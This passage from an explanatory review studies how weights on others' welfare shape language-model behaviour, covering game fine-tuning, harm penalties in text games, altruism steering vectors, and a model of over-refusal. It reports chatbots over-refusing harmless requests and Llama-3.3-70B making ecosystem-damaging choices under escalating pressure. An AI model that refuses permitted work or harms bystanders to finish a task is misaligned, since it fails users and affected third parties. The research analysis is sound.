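| Moral reward in fine-tuning | Another player's payoff, or a penalty for breaking a rule | Yes for a payoff, no for a rule |
| Moral penalty in text games | A label that marks an action as wrong | No |
| Weight on harmlessness in training | Examples or scores for safe answers | No |
| Steering strength | A direction in the model's internal activity | No |

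### A moral reward in fine-tuning

Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They called the two actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't just reproduce text about the game from its earlier training. They rewarded one version for its own payoff (α = 0) and another for the sum of both players' payoffs (α = 1).

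In this game, cooperating always loses the agent 1 point and gains its partner 3, so both thresholds for cooperation are at α = 1/3, a caring share of 0.25. Against tit-for-tat, the model with α = 0 learned to defect almost every time and the model with α = 1 learned to cooperate, which fits these thresholds. The experiment didn't test any α between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show where the behaviour changes.

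A third version was rewarded with its own payoff, minus 3 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. Defecting gains 1 point, so any penalty above 1 should deter it, and the model did learn to avoid this. But it was following a rule rather than weighing the partner's welfare, because the penalty would still be 3 points if the partner lost 300.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on other games. In one, each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if they choose differently. With a partner that chooses at random, defecting earns the pair an average total of 4 points and cooperating earns 1. An agent that maximised the total would defect, but the model trained with α = 1 cooperated almost every time. It seems to have learned a habit of cooperating rather than the objective of maximising the total. This is a serious obstacle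 to applying grid-world results to language models, because researchers mostly test grid-world agents in the same world they were trained in. Even if a language model's training reward has a precise α, that value may be a poor guide to how the model weighs other people's interests elsewhere.

According to *Pedagogical Games*, a model fine-tuned only on numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated environments. Training on games in which a group contributes to a shared fund had this effect, but training on two-player games of reciprocity did not. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes similar fine-tuning of GPT-4o, with only two settings, one self-interested and one moral.

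### Penalties in text games

The early work on text games used very small language models. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the harmful actions in 25 text adventures, distinguishing harm to others from harm to the player. Their agent used one language model to suggest actions and Q-learning to choose among them. If a second language model classified an action as immoral, the agent lowered its estimate of that action's value by 10 points.

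They chose 10 because it is in effect a ban. They didn't vary it, but they compared it with a milder method that subtracted 0.5 points from the reward for each immoral action. The harm score below adds up the severity of the agent's harmful actions towards others in an episode.

| Penalty | Judge | Harm score | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| 0.5 off the reward | Language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
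| 10 off the action's value | Language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| 0.5 off the reward | Perfect | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| 10 off the action's value | Perfect | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The agent kept acting even under a ban, because actions that the judge considers harmless have no penalty and there was always one available. But it didn't get far in the games, and a ban might well block progress later on. Expert walkthroughs finish the games with an average harm score of 14.12, even though they include few unnecessary immoral actions. The penalty also reduced the harm that the agent did to itself, so its effect wasn't specific to the welfare of others.

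MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, has separate labels for lowering other characters' well-being and for specific wrongs such as stealing. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of these games to vary a weight w after training. The agent chooses each action with probability

(1 − w) × game agent's probability + w × ethics classifier's probability.

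The game agent is built only to score points, and each classifier detects one type of harm. Since w mixes probabilities instead of returns, it doesn't convert to α. The table sets a random agent's harm at 100, and each harm column shows results for an agent steered against that harm.

| w | Points | Lowering others' well-being | Killing | Stealing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 177 | 162 | 134 | 142 |
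| 0.5 | 15.6 | 102 | 101 | 93 | 79 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 96 | 50 | 71 | 65 |
| Random agent | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

By w = 0.5, the agent has lost four fifths of its points lead over a random agent. Raising w from 0.5 to 1 halves the killing but hardly changes the harm to others' well-being. At w = 1, the agent ignores points and scores about as many as a random agent. It keeps acting because the games always require a choice.

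Much of this seemingly harsh trade-off probably comes from applying the weight so late. Mujtaba and colleagues trained another agent with a harm penalty from the start. It kept 27.7 points, and its harm to others' well-being was 106, almost as low as at w = 0.5. An agent that learns with the penalty can look for a harmless route to its goal, while one whose choices are half determined by something else can't carry out a plan that takes several steps.

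### Refusal as a form of freezing

A chatbot's closest equivalent to a no-op is a refusal. *Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how in 2023 Llama 2's chat models and Claude 2.1 refused questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. It adds that such refusals have since become less prominent.

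A simple calculation shows how over-refusal should depend on the weight. Suppose a chatbot earns 1 point for answering a harmless request, loses λ points for answering a harmful one and gets 0 for refusing. Half of all requests are harmful, but the chatbot sees only a risk score. The score averages 0 for harmless requests and d for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The chatbot does best by refusing whenever the score is above

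d/2 − (ln λ)/d.

A larger d means that it is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

| λ | d = 2: refuses harmless | d = 2: refuses harmful | d = 4: refuses harmless | d = 4: refuses harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 92% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 56% | 98% | 8% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.95% | 20% | 99.9% |

The transition happens at a different weight for each request, so the average refusal rate rises gradually. At high weights, nearly all the additional requests refused are harmless. With d = 2, raising λ from 10 to 100 makes the chatbot refuse another 34% of harmless requests and less than another 2% of harmful ones. A chatbot with d = 4 can have a much higher weight before it becomes useless.

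The evidence from real models doesn't cover a range of weights, so it can't show whether over-refusal rises steadily or abruptly. But *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why refusal spreads to harmless requests.

A training example's *gradient* is the direction it pushes the model's parameters. In the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients of harmful requests were similar to one another, so their effects added up. They were also closer to the gradient for refusing a risky-looking harmless prompt than to the gradient for answering it. Learning to refuse harmful requests therefore pushes the model towards refusing harmless ones too, and each push grows roughly in proportion to the weight on the harmful examples. Lowering that weight would weaken the push, but Chen, Hao and colleagues warn that the model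 might then refuse fewer harmful requests. They reduced over-refusal while keeping the full weight, partly by training the model to represent harmful and risky-looking harmless requests more differently, which corresponds to raising d in the table above.

Over-refusal can also get worse while the reward weights stay fixed. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for both safe answers and safe written reasoning. Its answers stopped getting safer early in training, but the reward for safer reasoning kept changing the model, which made it refuse more harmless requests.

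Removing the reward for helpfulness comes close to setting the caring share to 1. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that a search agent built on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct refused fewer than 15% of 300 harmless but risky-looking prompts with the helpfulness reward, and that the rate more than doubled without it. Some of the answers counted as refusals were useful and offered a safe alternative, so the benchmark probably overstates the refusal rate.

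Developers can also change the incentives instead of searching for the right weight. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), adding ambiguous but harmless prompts to the training mix reduced refusals and kept the model safe. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rewards safe answers according to how helpful they are and gives unsafe answers no reward, instead of using a weighted sum. A bare refusal gets little reward, so training favours careful answers, such as general safety advice in place of detailed instructions. This matters because a useful range of weights exists only if the model has a careful plan whose reward is high enough for the harm it risks, and this method encourages the model to develop one.

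Refusal rates also combine different kinds of concern. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour, how to fast for a month or how to get round a company's rules. The first could harm a third party, the second could harm the user and the third may only break a rule. Most harmlessness data mix all three, so a rise in refusals doesn't show that a model gives more weight to other people's welfare.

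### Turning up altruism inside the model

A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers add a multiple of it, called the steering strength, to that activity while the model is writing. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made a steering vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They had the model answer moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions, and used the average difference in its activity between the two as the vector. They tested strengths from −5 to 5.

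In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave an average of $15 at steering strength 0 and $55 at strength 3. An agent with a linear caring weight α would give nothing if α were below 1 and all $100 if α were above 1, because each dollar it gives up is worth one dollar to the other player. If each player's benefit instead grew with the logarithm of their money, the agent would give away a fraction equal to its caring share, α/(1 + α), and the two average gifts would correspond to α = 0.18 and α = 1.22. These values describe only the two gifts and don't provide a rule for converting steering strength to α.

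Increasing the steering strength also doesn't guarantee that others do at least as well as before, whereas increasing a caring weight does. As the strength fell below −2, the model started giving more again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite direction to altruism.

Above a strength of 3, the model's text began to break down. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese, used grandiose language and gave reasons that didn't match its choices. These changes reflect damage to the model rather than self-sacrifice. The model's words also changed more than its actions. In a game where it had to make amends for an earlier loss, a judge's rating of its altruism tripled between strengths 0 and 5, but the money it offered rose by only 50%.

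*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a better test of self-sacrifice. In one version of the dictator game, the other player receives 25 cents for each dollar given, so an agent with a linear weight should give only if α is above 4. In another version, the other player receives $4 for each dollar, and the threshold is α = 0.25. Steering towards altruism increased giving in the dictator games. Giving more at the worse exchange rate is self-sacrifice in the strict sense, although a model with a general preference for larger gifts would also give more. In a trust game, the unsteered model invested 16.4% of its money with another player. It invested 43.2% when steered towards altruism and 2.8% when steered away from it.

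Several studies have tried to distinguish changes in behaviour from damage to the model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) treats choosing a steering strength as a trade-off between the intended effect and distortion of the model's next-word predictions. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), task accuracy stayed high at the strengths where moral steering vectors usefully changed the model's preferences, and fell slightly at higher strengths.

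*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the distinction in the refusal table to models that must decide whether to act or hold back. Steering can shift the threshold at which a model acts, or it can damage the model's ability to tell when it should act from when it should hold back. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, one of the models, no steering strength passed the study's test for whether this ability stayed stable. Over-refusal studies would be more informative if they measured both the threshold and this ability.

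### Third parties and long tasks

Another experiment isolates harm to third parties by keeping the model fixed and raising the pressure on it. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, gave models decisions that could damage ecosystems, in six steps from a neutral request to maximal pressure. Llama-3.3-70B made no harmful choices in the first four steps, even under a threat to shut it down. It made 30 harmful choices out of 50 in the fifth step and 40 out of 50 in the sixth.

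Making the task more important has much the same effect as lowering α, so this jump resembles a transition. But the steps don't raise the pressure by equal amounts, and the fifth includes an instruction to ignore side effects, so the model may simply have followed it. After further training on documented links between people, ecosystems and AI, the model made no harmful choices in 300 decisions.

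There is very little evidence about agents doing long tasks among real bystanders. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, steered agents that typed commands into a computer. Whenever a detector flagged a harmful step, they chose the steering strength that maximised 0.6 times a safety score plus 0.4 times a usefulness score. They kept those weights fixed and tested the steering on single steps from malicious tasks, in a sealed-off environment where there was nobody to harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* includes an absent team whose work the agents can damage, but it compares only one penalty with none. Neither experiment shows at what weight a language-model agent would start to protect bystanders, or at what weight it would give up its task for them.
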